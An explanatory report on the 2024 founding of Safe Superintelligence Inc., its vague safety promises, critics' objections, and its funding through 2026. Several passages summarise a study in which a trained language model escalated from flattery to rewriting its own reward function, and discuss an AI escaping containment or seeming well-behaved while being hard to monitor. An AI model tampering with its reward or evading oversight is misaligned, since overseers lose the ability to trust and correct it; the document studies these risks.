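# The launch of Safe Superintelligence Inc. and US AI policy in the week of 19 June 2024

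## What was announced on 19 June 2024, and by whom?

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), an American artificial intelligence company, on 19 June 2024. They announced it on the social network X and on the company's website, a single page of just over 200 words. They promised to build a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing until they had done so. They said the company had "one goal and one product". Most of the attention went to Sutskever, who had resigned the month before as chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

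A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans in almost every intellectual task. The nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as humans across most such tasks. Christiaan Hetzner (2024) explains in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, published in *Fortune*, that experts expect machines to keep improving once they reach AGI. Some of these experts, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, regard what comes after AGI as a danger to humanity's existence. Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, want. People can correct or switch off a weak system that pursues the wrong thing, but they might not be able to do this with a superintelligence.

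Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, worries about that outcome. In a weekly series, he sorts AI news under headings, quotes researchers and critics, and adds his own judgement. The series reached *AI #197* (2026) on 3 December 2026. Writing about the launch of SSI in *AI #69*, he credited Sutskever with the best of intentions but called a new company aimed explicitly at superintelligence "The Worst Possible Thing". The same instalment covered amendments to the California AI safety bill SB 1047, Donald Trump's remarks on AI, and the arrival of a former director of the National Security Agency on OpenAI's board.

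### The founders

Sutskever made his name in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2012 he worked with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky on AlexNet, a network for labelling images. Its success transformed computer vision and, many people say, began the current era of AI. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Sutskever was its research director, but Hetzner points out that he received top billing, above the two co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He later became chief scientist. He and Jan Leike also ran OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to keep advanced AIs under control so that they do not wipe out humanity. According to Time, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power.

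Gross had a business background. He had co-founded a startup named Cue and led AI work at Apple, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announces new startup to tackle safe superintelligence*, and then became an investor. He invested in Keen Technologies, where the programmer John Carmack was trying to reach AGI by unconventional methods. In *'OpenAI Original'*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler described Gross as arguably the most active investor in AI at the time.

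Levy was the least known of the three. He had led optimisation work at OpenAI, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI co-founder starts new company to build ‘safe superintelligence’* also describes him as an expert in AI privacy. In machine learning, optimisation means adjusting a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors, which is an important part of building a large model.

Sutskever took the title of chief scientist at SSI. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that Sutskever described his actual job as "responsible for revolutionary breakthroughs", according to ETCentric's *Sutskever Targets Safe Superintelligence with New Company*. Gross was chief executive until he left for Meta in June 2025. Sutskever then took over, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

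### The break with OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Board members Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted for the removal. Greg Brockman, the chair, opposed it and resigned at once. Employees revolted, and on 20 November Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman was reinstated, but Sutskever did not return to the board, and the public saw almost nothing of him until he announced his departure from OpenAI on 14 May 2024.

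Sutskever explained himself more fully two years later, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". At the board's request, he set out his concerns in a 52-page document, Calcalist reported. He also testified that he deliberately stayed off the internet during the weekend after the vote, so he did not know at first about the staff revolt. According to Fortune (2026), he said he signed the letter for Altman's reinstatement because he wanted to save the company from destruction.

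SSI was at least partly the outcome of a quarrel about safety. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, the turmoil at OpenAI centred on whether its leaders were putting business ahead of safety. Hinton told Bloomberg in June 2024 that Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and Altman had not. But the complaints that Sutskever confirmed in court concerned Altman's honesty and his way of setting executives against one another. When Sutskever left OpenAI, he also wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

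Leike, who resigned a few days after Sutskever, openly accused the company of letting safety take a back seat to "shiny products". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sutskever mentioned only a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him and gave no details until the project, SSI, was announced a month later.

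### The statement, claim by claim

The founders opened with a forecast: "Superintelligence is within reach." They gave no date or evidence, and it was a bold claim in June 2024. That same week Mowshowitz quoted an account of an experiment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with a list of the weaknesses of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then near the top of the rankings. GPT-4o got basic details of images wrong, could not code very well and did worse on long inputs. But the list ended with the judgement that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, would very likely solve these problems. People who expected scaling to keep working therefore had grounds to think that superintelligence was not far off.

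The founders said SSI would be the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it would release no product until it had a safe superintelligence. (They used the initials SSI for both the company and this goal.) It would therefore give up the lessons and income that come from gradual release, the usual policy among the large developers. Under that policy, developers put each stronger model into public use so that they and society can learn from it and customers help to pay for the next one.

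The founders wrote that they "approach safety and capabilities in tandem" and regard both as technical problems that call for engineering and scientific breakthroughs. Capabilities are what a model can do. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team had depended on the rest of the company for its computing power. If the same people work on both safety and capabilities, no one can take computing power from one group to give to the other. This looks like a lesson from Sutskever's time at OpenAI, though the founders did not present it as one. The drawback is that there would be no separate safety team to complain when it loses an argument. Outsiders knew about the trouble over computing power at OpenAI largely because Leike had complained.

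SSI's central promise was to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" and to do so "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Read literally, this means capability research has to wait when safety research stalls. But the founders proposed no way to measure whether safety is ahead of capabilities, and they named no one who would call a halt. Without a measure and someone to apply it, the promise is compatible with both great caution and an ordinary race.

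"This way, we can scale in peace," the founders wrote. They said their business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but did not describe the model. A company without products has no sales targets and no customers waiting for the next version, so to that extent the claim is true almost by definition. But the company does have investors, whom the founders described as "aligned" with the goal, and investors generally want a return at some point. The claim covers only "short-term" pressures, so it does not rule out pressure to provide a return later.

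Abram Brown, who edits the weekend section of The Information, was blunter and wrote of "the total absence of any business plan". He worried that venture capital firms would risk their backers' money, including money from public pension funds, on a company whose founders seemed to have little interest in revenue or profit. He didn't object to rich people spending their own money on SSI, but thought anyone who contributed should regard the money as a philanthropic donation.

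The rest of the page was largely a recruiting notice. SSI was an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, where the founders had "deep roots" and could hire well. They wanted a "lean, cracked team" ("cracked" is slang for exceptionally skilled). Sutskever wrote on X, in a post quoted by Quartz, that the company would succeed through "revolutionary breakthroughs produced by a small cracked team". The founders were evidently betting that a few very good researchers could substitute for a large organisation. That is a little hard to reconcile with their intention to scale, unless most of the money goes on computers instead of salaries.

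### What the founders told Bloomberg

Sutskever and Gross also spoke that day to Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg, and Siegler reproduced much of Vance's article. Sutskever said that the superintelligence would be the company's first product and that SSI would "not do anything else up until then". He said this would spare it the pressures of running "a large and complicated product" and of a "competitive rat race". Vance described the plan slightly more cautiously, writing that SSI had no near-term intention of selling products or services.

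Gross told The Information that the company would have problems, but that raising capital would not be one of them. Sutskever would not discuss investors or sums. Brown doubted the plan but believed Gross about the money, and expected many people to invest out of fear of AI and some to invest to annoy Altman. They were right about the funding, since the company had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

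Sutskever said very little about Altman. He told Vance that their relationship was "good" and that Altman knew about the new venture "in broad strokes". Asked about the months since the board's vote, he said it had been "very strange" and that he did not know if he could give a better answer than that.

Vance called SSI in some ways a throwback to the original OpenAI, a research organisation that set out to build an AGI. Siegler had the same thought and compared the name to Coca-Cola Classic, the label Coca-Cola used when it brought back its old recipe after customers rejected the new one. Vance explained that the original OpenAI had not lasted because it needed vast sums for computing power, which led it into a close partnership with Microsoft and helped push it towards products that earn revenue. Vance thought every major AI developer faced some version of the same problem.

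SSI's funding, however, differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders, meant to create value for everyone. When it later took investors' money, it capped their returns and left control with the nonprofit's board. SSI had investors from its first day, and Hetzner observed that the founders had not disclosed whether it would also cap investors' returns.

### What the founders left out

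SSI also declined to tell the *New York Times* who those investors were or how much the company had raised, according to ETCentric. The founders mentioned no outside body with the power to inspect or stop their work, and no internal board with that duty. The omission is striking because Sutskever had belonged to a board that used its formal power to dismiss a chief executive in November 2023 but could not make the decision last. He may have concluded that having the right people in charge matters more than formal oversight, but the public had only the founders' word that they were the right people.

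The founders said nothing about their method except that they hoped for breakthroughs. This is partly excusable, because a launch page is a poor place for a research programme, and developers who think they have a promising idea have reason to keep it from competitors. The lack of any safety test is harder to defend, because a company can say what result would convince it that a system is safe without revealing how it plans to build one. Sutskever did say, in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, that he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not "trust and safety", the industry's name for work such as content moderation.

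## How was the superintelligence to be made safe?

In June 2024 Sutskever briefly described what a safe superintelligence would be like but said almost nothing about how to build one. He compared its safety to nuclear safety and said, in remarks Mowshowitz quoted, that "at the most basic level" the system should not harm humanity on a large scale. Beyond that, he said he would like it to be a force for good, working from values that had served liberal democracies well over the past few hundred years, such as liberty and democracy.

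A machine that did nothing would meet the first requirement, which only limits what the system may do. The second requires the machine to act well, so someone has to choose its values and decide what happens when they conflict. Those values could also conflict with the first requirement. A superintelligence trying to prevent large-scale harm might conclude that the surest way is to watch everyone and stop people from building dangerous things, which would leave little liberty. Sutskever did not say which should take priority. He was tentative about the list of values and left open how much harm counts as large-scale. Mowshowitz asked whether Sutskever had worked out what a safe superintelligence would look like and answered "not really, no", which seems fair.

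### The comparison with nuclear safety

Sutskever had already used the nuclear comparison in July 2023, while he was at OpenAI, in an interview with Sven Strohband. According to the transcript in *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he said people who build a reactor want its energy but must make sure it won't melt down, even in an earthquake or if someone tries to smash a truck into it. He regarded alignment as the same kind of problem.

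The comparison with nuclear safety implies a high standard. Reactor engineers have to plan for rare accidents and sabotage before they switch anything on, whereas a content moderator can tolerate some errors because one offensive reply does limited damage and the company can fix the fault the next day. The comparison also suggests a role for outside regulators, since nuclear operators answer to them. In 2023 Sutskever mentioned OpenAI's suggestion that an international organisation could set standards for AI vastly more powerful than GPT-4. A year later SSI's founders kept the nuclear comparison but proposed no regulator.

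The comparison with nuclear safety breaks down because AI developers know less about their systems than reactor builders did. Physicists understood the basics of chain reactions before anyone built a large reactor. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first one in Chicago in 1942, they had rods to stop the reaction and ran it at about half a watt. AI developers have mostly built large models first and then tried to work out what happens inside them. The gap is wider for superintelligence, because nobody has a design from which engineers could calculate safety margins. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the subject was hard to discuss because it concerned systems "that we don't know how to build".

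A superintelligence with the wrong goals might look for weak points in its containment, which a reactor doesn't do. Mowshowitz compared restraining an AI to shutting away a box of cookies, which helps people who are mildly tempted but doesn't stop those who badly want them. He argued that such restraints help most when the AI is least dangerous. A more capable system is better at getting out, and its makers may think the restraints work simply because it has not yet seen a reason to try. On this view, a superintelligence is more like a deliberate attacker than a natural hazard, but reactor engineers don't expect attackers to be cleverer than they are.

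The comparison also leaves out political and social problems that worried Sutskever, and reactor engineering has little to offer on them. He told Strohband that even if alignment were solved, people with their own interests would control these systems, and he hoped that superintelligence itself would help with that problem. He also feared that no good arrangement would last, because natural selection applies to ideas and organisations too. He said one possible answer was for people to become part AI, using brain implants like those Neuralink develops.

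### Was there a plan?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, asked SSI for its alignment plan. He offered to listen to any plan he couldn't refute in 120 seconds, and complained that the founders had said nothing their predecessors hadn't. Mowshowitz was glad that they had nuclear safety in mind, but he could see only an intention to treat alignment as an engineering problem.

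They were right about what the founders had made public. But probably no developer would pass Yudkowsky's test. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be expected to cause human extinction. His rejection of SSI's plan would therefore not show that it was worse than anyone else's. *The Problem* also points out that Sutskever signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One might expect someone who takes the danger that seriously to say more about how to avoid it.

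Sutskever might have had a plan and kept it private. One respectable reason for secrecy, which Mowshowitz relayed from the researcher Andrew Critch, is that all research that advances safety carries some risk of bringing AGI closer. A good alignment method could also help someone build a more capable model. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about why people learn so much more reliably than models do, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss in detail.

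The same interview, seventeen months after the launch, suggests that SSI had no finished plan to hide. Patel asked what SSI would do differently to make superintelligence go well. Sutskever replied that he had some promising ideas about generalisation, meaning how well a system applies what it has learned to new situations, and wanted to find out if they were correct. "It's an attempt," he said. The critics of 2024 seem to have been about right in guessing that SSI was making a research bet and that its safety depended on the bet succeeding.

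### Measuring whether safety is ahead

On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, commenters questioned the promise that safety would always remain ahead of capabilities. One asked what that meant in practice, since it could range from doing the bare minimum to make a product tolerable to society to investing so much that independent experts see a 90% chance of solving alignment before anyone builds something dangerous. Another asked when safety had ever been ahead, since getting it there would mean holding capabilities back.

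Safety and capabilities have no common unit, so nobody can directly measure which is ahead. SSI's promise to keep safety ahead makes more sense as a rule that developers must produce agreed evidence that they can control a stronger system before they build it. Someone has to say in advance what evidence would be enough. Asked how SSI would decide what counts as safe, Sutskever said in Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (September 2024) that this would take significant research and that he didn't want to claim there were definitive answers yet. This meant that SSI could not yet tell whether it was keeping its promise.

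OpenAI's leaders have since come closer to stating such a rule. According to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, who now holds Sutskever's old post as chief scientist, wants international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety bars. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each increase. These are only proposals, and OpenAI's own record is open to criticism. Still, an outsider could check whether a developer had met a set bar before going further.

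The bar also has to measure the right thing, and research from the week of SSI's launch suggests that this is hard. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, another large AI developer, studied what happens when training rewards the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rewards some of a model's outputs, and training makes similar outputs more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task.

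The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks, each of which offered a more serious way to cheat than the one before. The model could first earn reward by echoing a user's political views, then by praising bad poetry, and later by cheating on engineering tests. In the final task, it could rewrite the function that calculated its own reward. Mowshowitz reported that an ordinary version of the model never cheated on the engineering tests and never tampered with its reward. After training on the earlier tasks, the model sometimes tampered with its reward without being told to, though rarely.

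The researchers had designed the sequence to draw this behaviour out, so the result does not show how often a commercial model would do the same. They suggested that tampering was rare because a few examples of cheating have little effect compared with the millions of examples in a model's earlier training. Mowshowitz found this only mildly reassuring. He argued that real scoring systems make the same sort of mistake, because people do give higher ratings to answers that match their politics. He expected a more capable model to find more mistakes it could get away with exploiting.

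The ordinary model would have passed a test for tampering, but faults in later training, each fairly mild on its own, changed the result. This is awkward for a company that promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities. It would have to repeat its tests as training went on, and look for faults in the scoring as well as in the model.

That experiment is more than two years old and used a model far weaker than today's. By September 2026 Mowshowitz called it alarming that Astra, an OpenAI model, had poor monitorability, meaning that people had difficulty following what it was doing and why. Poor monitorability makes it harder for a developer to tell a well-behaved model from one that has learned to look well-behaved.

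### Trusting the builder

The LessWrong commenters also worried that Sutskever would be judging his own work. One wrote that no individual should be the final arbiter of whether a superintelligence is safe, least of all someone building it. This commenter wanted a panel of independent technical experts to review the plan, and wanted most of the plan in place before anyone built the dangerous system.

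Others doubted Sutskever in particular. One commenter thought his part in the OpenAI board crisis showed too little integrity and courage for the job, but admitted to knowing only the public story. Another asked why he had said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI when he left, then started a competitor a month later.

The farewell message is weak evidence, because people are polite when they leave. The board crisis is stronger evidence. Sutskever showed some courage in acting on his concerns against a powerful chief executive, but he gave way within days when the staff revolted. If safety research at SSI ever falls behind, someone will have to stop work while colleagues and investors want to carry on, under pressure similar to what made him change his mind. In his favour, he told Patel that he had refused an offer from Meta to buy SSI while it was raising money at a valuation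 of $32 billion. This suggests that he cares about more than money, but it is little evidence of whether he would stop work, since turning Meta down allowed him to continue.

The argument for outside review would hold even if everyone trusted Sutskever, because an honest builder can make mistakes. It has grown stronger since 2024, as he is now chief executive and both decides how fast to go and oversees the research. SSI's *Updates* (2025) reproduces the message he sent to staff and investors when he took over, which said that the technical team would continue to report to him.

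One commenter took a kinder view, arguing that a high-integrity version of SSI could do good by spending a great deal of venture capital on alignment. The commenter did not expect this to happen, and added that it would not stop other developers from releasing dangerous systems. SSI did raise the money, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it has paid for alignment work. SSI itself might have trouble working that out, because its founders treat safety and capabilities as a single job.

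### Safety after the change of paradigm

In the September 2024 interview, Sutskever told Reuters that SSI had "identified a mountain" different from the one he had worked on before. He said that the paradigm would change at the top, so researchers would have to rethink what they know about AI, and that the most important safety work on superintelligence would happen then.

If the crucial safety work can begin only after the breakthrough, capabilities will be ahead of safety at the moment when they matter most, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep safety ahead. The promise could still be kept if researchers discovered the new method in a small and fairly harmless system, did the safety work on that, and only then built a large one. This is plausible, since Sutskever pointed out to Patel that AlexNet had needed only two graphics processors. But it requires a pause between the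 discovery and the large system, and the founders had also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible. Sutskever did not tell Reuters that he planned such a pause.

### Caring about sentient life

By November 2025 Sutskever had proposed a new goal, telling Patel that companies should build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. He argued that people feel some empathy for animals, probably because the brain uses the same circuits to model others as it uses to model itself, and that an AI might come to care about other minds in the same way.

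Much of this argument relies on analogy. Sutskever assumed that the AI would be sentient, and he didn't explain why a trained network would reuse its circuits as a brain does. His example of human empathy for animals also partly counts against him, because he granted that this empathy might not be big enough, and it hasn't stopped people from farming animals. People might want a superintelligence to care more about them than they care about animals.

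Patel raised a different objection. If AIs are sentient, there could eventually be trillions of them, and humans would make up a tiny share of the beings the superintelligence cared about. An AI that weighed everyone's interests might then have little reason to leave humans in charge. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one, but he still thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to draw on. He also said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. A year later, according to Constantin, Altman and Brockman were asking for something similar.

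In 2024 he had wanted to protect humanity and had mentioned the values of liberal democracy. In the interview he put sentient life first, though he later loosened this to caring for sentient life, caring for people, being democratic, or some combination. He also said that a sufficiently powerful system that pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly might produce results people would not like. He suggested that the answer might be not to build a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense. Humans tire of one reward and move on to another, which keeps them from pursuing anything without limit.

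He suggested that alignment is difficult because models generalise unreliably. A model's ability to learn human values is fragile, as is its ability to act on them, so both may fail in situations unlike its training. If researchers could make models generalise as well as people do, part of the alignment problem might go away. This would explain how SSI could work on safety and capabilities together, since better generalisation would serve both.

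*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* gives some reason for doubt. The model in that experiment did generalise, but it learned the wrong lesson and went from flattery to tampering with its reward. Better generalisation helps only if the model learns what its trainers meant rather than what they rewarded. Sutskever might reply that a person usually grasps the difference and that a better learner would too. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say what better generalisation would do.

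He did make one prediction that others can check. He said that as AI began to feel more powerful, all the companies would become much more paranoid about safety, and fierce rivals would start to work together on it. The proposals from OpenAI's leaders in 2026 fit the first part reasonably well. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki even accepted that OpenAI would hold back further scaling unilaterally if it had to.

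### What SSI has published

Sutskever told Reuters in 2024 that he hoped SSI would share some of its safety work, "perhaps not all of it, but certainly some", depending on circumstances. In December 2025 the company's updates page had two entries, one about funding and one about the change of leadership. On 26 August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了* that SSI had released no research results, and that its website had long offered little more than a mission statement and a recruiting link. Outsiders therefore had no safety research to test or policy to hold the company to.

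In July 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, agreed to invest in SSI after what it described as deep exposure to the company's secret research, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). But Nvidia was deciding whether to invest and supply computing power, and it had chips to sell, so its review was a poor substitute for the panel of independent experts that one LessWrong commenter had wanted.

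## Could a company without products stay out of the race?

SSI's founders thought that selling AI makes it harder to build AI safely. They argued that customers expect a better version soon and rivals may launch theirs first, so a company that sells AI sets deadlines and moves its researchers onto whatever the next version needs. When safety work threatens a deadline, managers are tempted to cut it short. A company without products has no such deadlines, so it can take its time.

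People who study AI risk use "race dynamics" to mean the pressure on each developer to move faster and take more risk because its rivals might get there first. Giving up products removes some of that pressure. But a company that wants to build superintelligence still has rivals with the same aim, and it still needs money, staff and chips from people with their own plans. One commenter asked in June 2024 how SSI would get large numbers of graphics processors while staying insulated from commercial pressure.

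### The case for releasing early

OpenAI had argued for the opposite policy in February 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman wrote that developers should release weaker systems first and learn from how people use them, so that they would have more than one chance to get things right. He also thought gradual release would give the public, governments and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. If developers released nothing until they had a superintelligence, everyone else would have to adjust at once.

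Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point in November 2025. He told Sutskever that aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and that he couldn't think of a field where engineers had made something safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand.

This is a strong argument for systems whose failures people can survive. Investigators can study a crashed plane and change the next one, but people might not get a second attempt after building a superintelligence with the wrong goals. For superintelligence, the argument therefore depends largely on whether lessons from weak systems apply to much stronger ones. Constantin reports that OpenAI's leaders now want limits on superintelligence, which suggests they have become less sure that release is enough.

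Gradual release also has a drawback that is easy to miss in Altman's argument: each impressive product gives rivals something to beat. One company's restraint apparently does little to prevent this unless its rivals also hold back. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, the race sped up anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Its earlier decision to wait may have delayed the rush by a few months.

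### The disputes of June 2024

Mowshowitz was dismayed by the launch but conceded that having no products was "an improvement". Others saw a pattern in the history of earlier labs. OpenAI began partly as a counterweight to Google's DeepMind, Anthropic began as a more cautious alternative to OpenAI, and both became leading competitors. One commenter wrote that a disgruntled engineer leaves to start a safer organisation, then market forces, greed and power take over and the world has one more competitor.

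A more sympathetic commenter replied, in effect, that what a company releases matters as well as what it builds. The commenter argued that without intermediate products, SSI would put less pressure on its rivals and be freer to study safety problems specific to superintelligence instead of fixing chatbot outputs. The commenter wished every AGI developer had the same policy, and mentioned getting a notification about Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet while typing.

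Someone else pointed out that rivals might become more paranoid and assume SSI was ahead of them, but thought this was probably the weaker consideration. That seems right for 2024, when SSI had only just launched, but the worry grows with the company's resources. Competitors can test a product to see how good it is, but they can only guess at secret research, and they might overestimate it when the researcher is Sutskever.

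Another commenter couldn't see how the plan made sense, because SSI would have to reach superintelligence before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while doing more safety work, with less money, a smaller team and a late start. If SSI can't get there first, the safety of its superintelligence may not matter much, because the world will already have someone else's. But if it can, it is a serious competitor, and the others have reason to hurry. SSI could avoid both problems by finding a safety method that other developers adopt, but it would have to share the method.

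Some people doubted that anyone was close to superintelligence. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, joked on X that SSI was bound to succeed, because a superintelligence that nobody ever achieves is guaranteed to be safe. On his view, the company would waste investors' money but pose little danger. His skepticism is harder to defend now. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, although he added that they might not. Domingos could still be right that SSI won't be the company to build a superintelligence.

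### Money, chips and a takeover attempt

SSI soon answered the doubts about funding. On 4 September 2024 it announced that it had raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and DST Global. The round valued the company at $5 billion, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In spring 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks led that round, and Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia also took part, according to Inshorts' *Google, NVIDIA invest in OpenAI co-founder Ilya's SSI*, which relayed a Reuters report. SSI still had nothing to sell, but its valuation had risen more than sixfold in about seven months.

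Google Cloud announced in April 2025 that it would supply SSI with tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. SSI relied mainly on these until the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google was therefore SSI's supplier, one of its competitors and, through Alphabet, a part-owner. There is no evidence that Google used this position to influence SSI's research, but depending on a competitor for computers meant that SSI hadn't really left the race.

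SSI was founded to stay out of the race, but in 2025 it lost a senior figure to a competitor. Meta tried and failed to buy the company in the first half of that year, but it did hire Gross, who left SSI on 29 June for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Sutskever later told Patel that nobody else at SSI had gone to Meta, which suggests that the researchers believed in the work or at least expected their shares to gain value.

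The departure also affected the founders' launch promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). A year later, Sutskever, whose job was to produce revolutionary breakthroughs, was also running the company. In July 2025 he told staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

### Sutskever's case for research over scale

Sutskever explained in his interview with Patel why he thought a company of SSI's size could compete. He divided recent AI history into periods, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) lists as an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026, give or take a few years.

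During the age of scaling, developers had a recipe that reliably produced better models. Companies liked it because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas research can take years and produce nothing. But the data for the first stage of training is finite. Sutskever also doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what models could do, though he agreed it would make a difference. He thought the field now had more companies than ideas.

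If that is right, a late start matters less, because the leaders are ahead in a method that is nearing its limits. Sutskever added that good ideas don't need the largest computers at first. He said no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used more than 64 of that era's graphics processors.

He then argued that SSI had more computing power for research than people supposed. It had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, but he said that they spend much of their money on inference (running finished models for customers). They also employ engineers and salespeople to support their products, and some of their researchers work on product features. He said that the difference in what remains for research is therefore much smaller.

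Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. That is more each year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger companies split their research among many projects and kinds of data, and that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others that its idea was correct.

Sutskever seems to have understated the gap, though his claim that SSI could afford to test its idea is more convincing. If SSI spent its entire $3 billion on experiments over three years, and nothing on salaries, it would spend $1 billion a year. OpenAI would have to divide its spending on experiments equally among five or six projects before each was as small as SSI's whole programme. That is possible, but OpenAI would still have much more to spend in total, and it could move everything to one project if that project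 began to look promising.

Progress since then counts against the idea that the leaders would stall. By November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models, and Mowshowitz described capabilities as advancing "scary fast". This doesn't refute Sutskever, since the leaders do research as well as scaling, and some of the progress may come from new ideas. But if the leaders are finding those ideas too, SSI has less of an advantage.

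### Sutskever's second thoughts about the straight shot

Patel also asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He still saw merit in avoiding market competition, but gave two reasons why the company might change its plan. The practical one was that superintelligence might take a long time to build. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away, though SSI's launch announcement had called superintelligence "within reach".

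The other reason was that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do can be interesting, but it doesn't compare to watching an AI do it. He now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and said that even a straight shot would involve some gradual release. The open question was what to release first. Altman had made a similar argument in 2023.

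His idea of the product had also changed. In a passage quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, he said that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined a system like a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is a great and eager student. SSI could send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error.

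This undermines the original plan more than Sutskever acknowledged. In June 2024 SSI planned to finish a safe superintelligence and then release it. But a student becomes a superintelligence only after release, by learning things its makers didn't teach it. Laboratory tests could show that the student behaved well at release, but not how it would behave after a year of work in a hospital or a bank. SSI would need to watch it in use and correct it, but a company without products gives up the chance to learn this way.

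Sutskever was also vague about how SSI would make money. When Patel asked him, he said that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer would reveal itself.

### The Nvidia partnership

On 27 July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia made what both companies called a substantial investment and gave SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. SSI wrote on X that the deal would multiply its computing power by ten within 12 months, and added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

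This fits what Sutskever told Patel, because he had claimed only to have enough computing power to test his idea, and he expected the new age of research to use big computers. It also means SSI was moving from the stage where a small company can do well to the stage where size matters. Levy seemed pleased, writing that deep learning happens when a "small, cracked team operates a big computer" and that the computer had just got bigger.

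Nvidia is a less awkward supplier than Google, since selling chips is its main business. But it also sells them to SSI's rivals, and Dina notes that OpenAI is deploying the same generation of chips. According to NVIDIA (2026), the two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future platforms, drawing on SSI's insights into where AI is going. If those insights are useful, they will improve the computers that other companies buy, including SSI's rivals, so SSI may speed up its rivals without releasing a model. The announcement nonetheless described SSI, as in 2024, as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product.

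Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict. Without a confirmed figure, SSI's total funding is hard to calculate, and published totals differ widely. The Decoder gave about $2 billion in July 2026, which matches the 2025 round alone. The first two rounds add up to $3 billion, the figure Sutskever gave Patel. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cited a total of more than $7 billion from PitchBook, which tracks private investments, and Globes gave $7 billion a month later.

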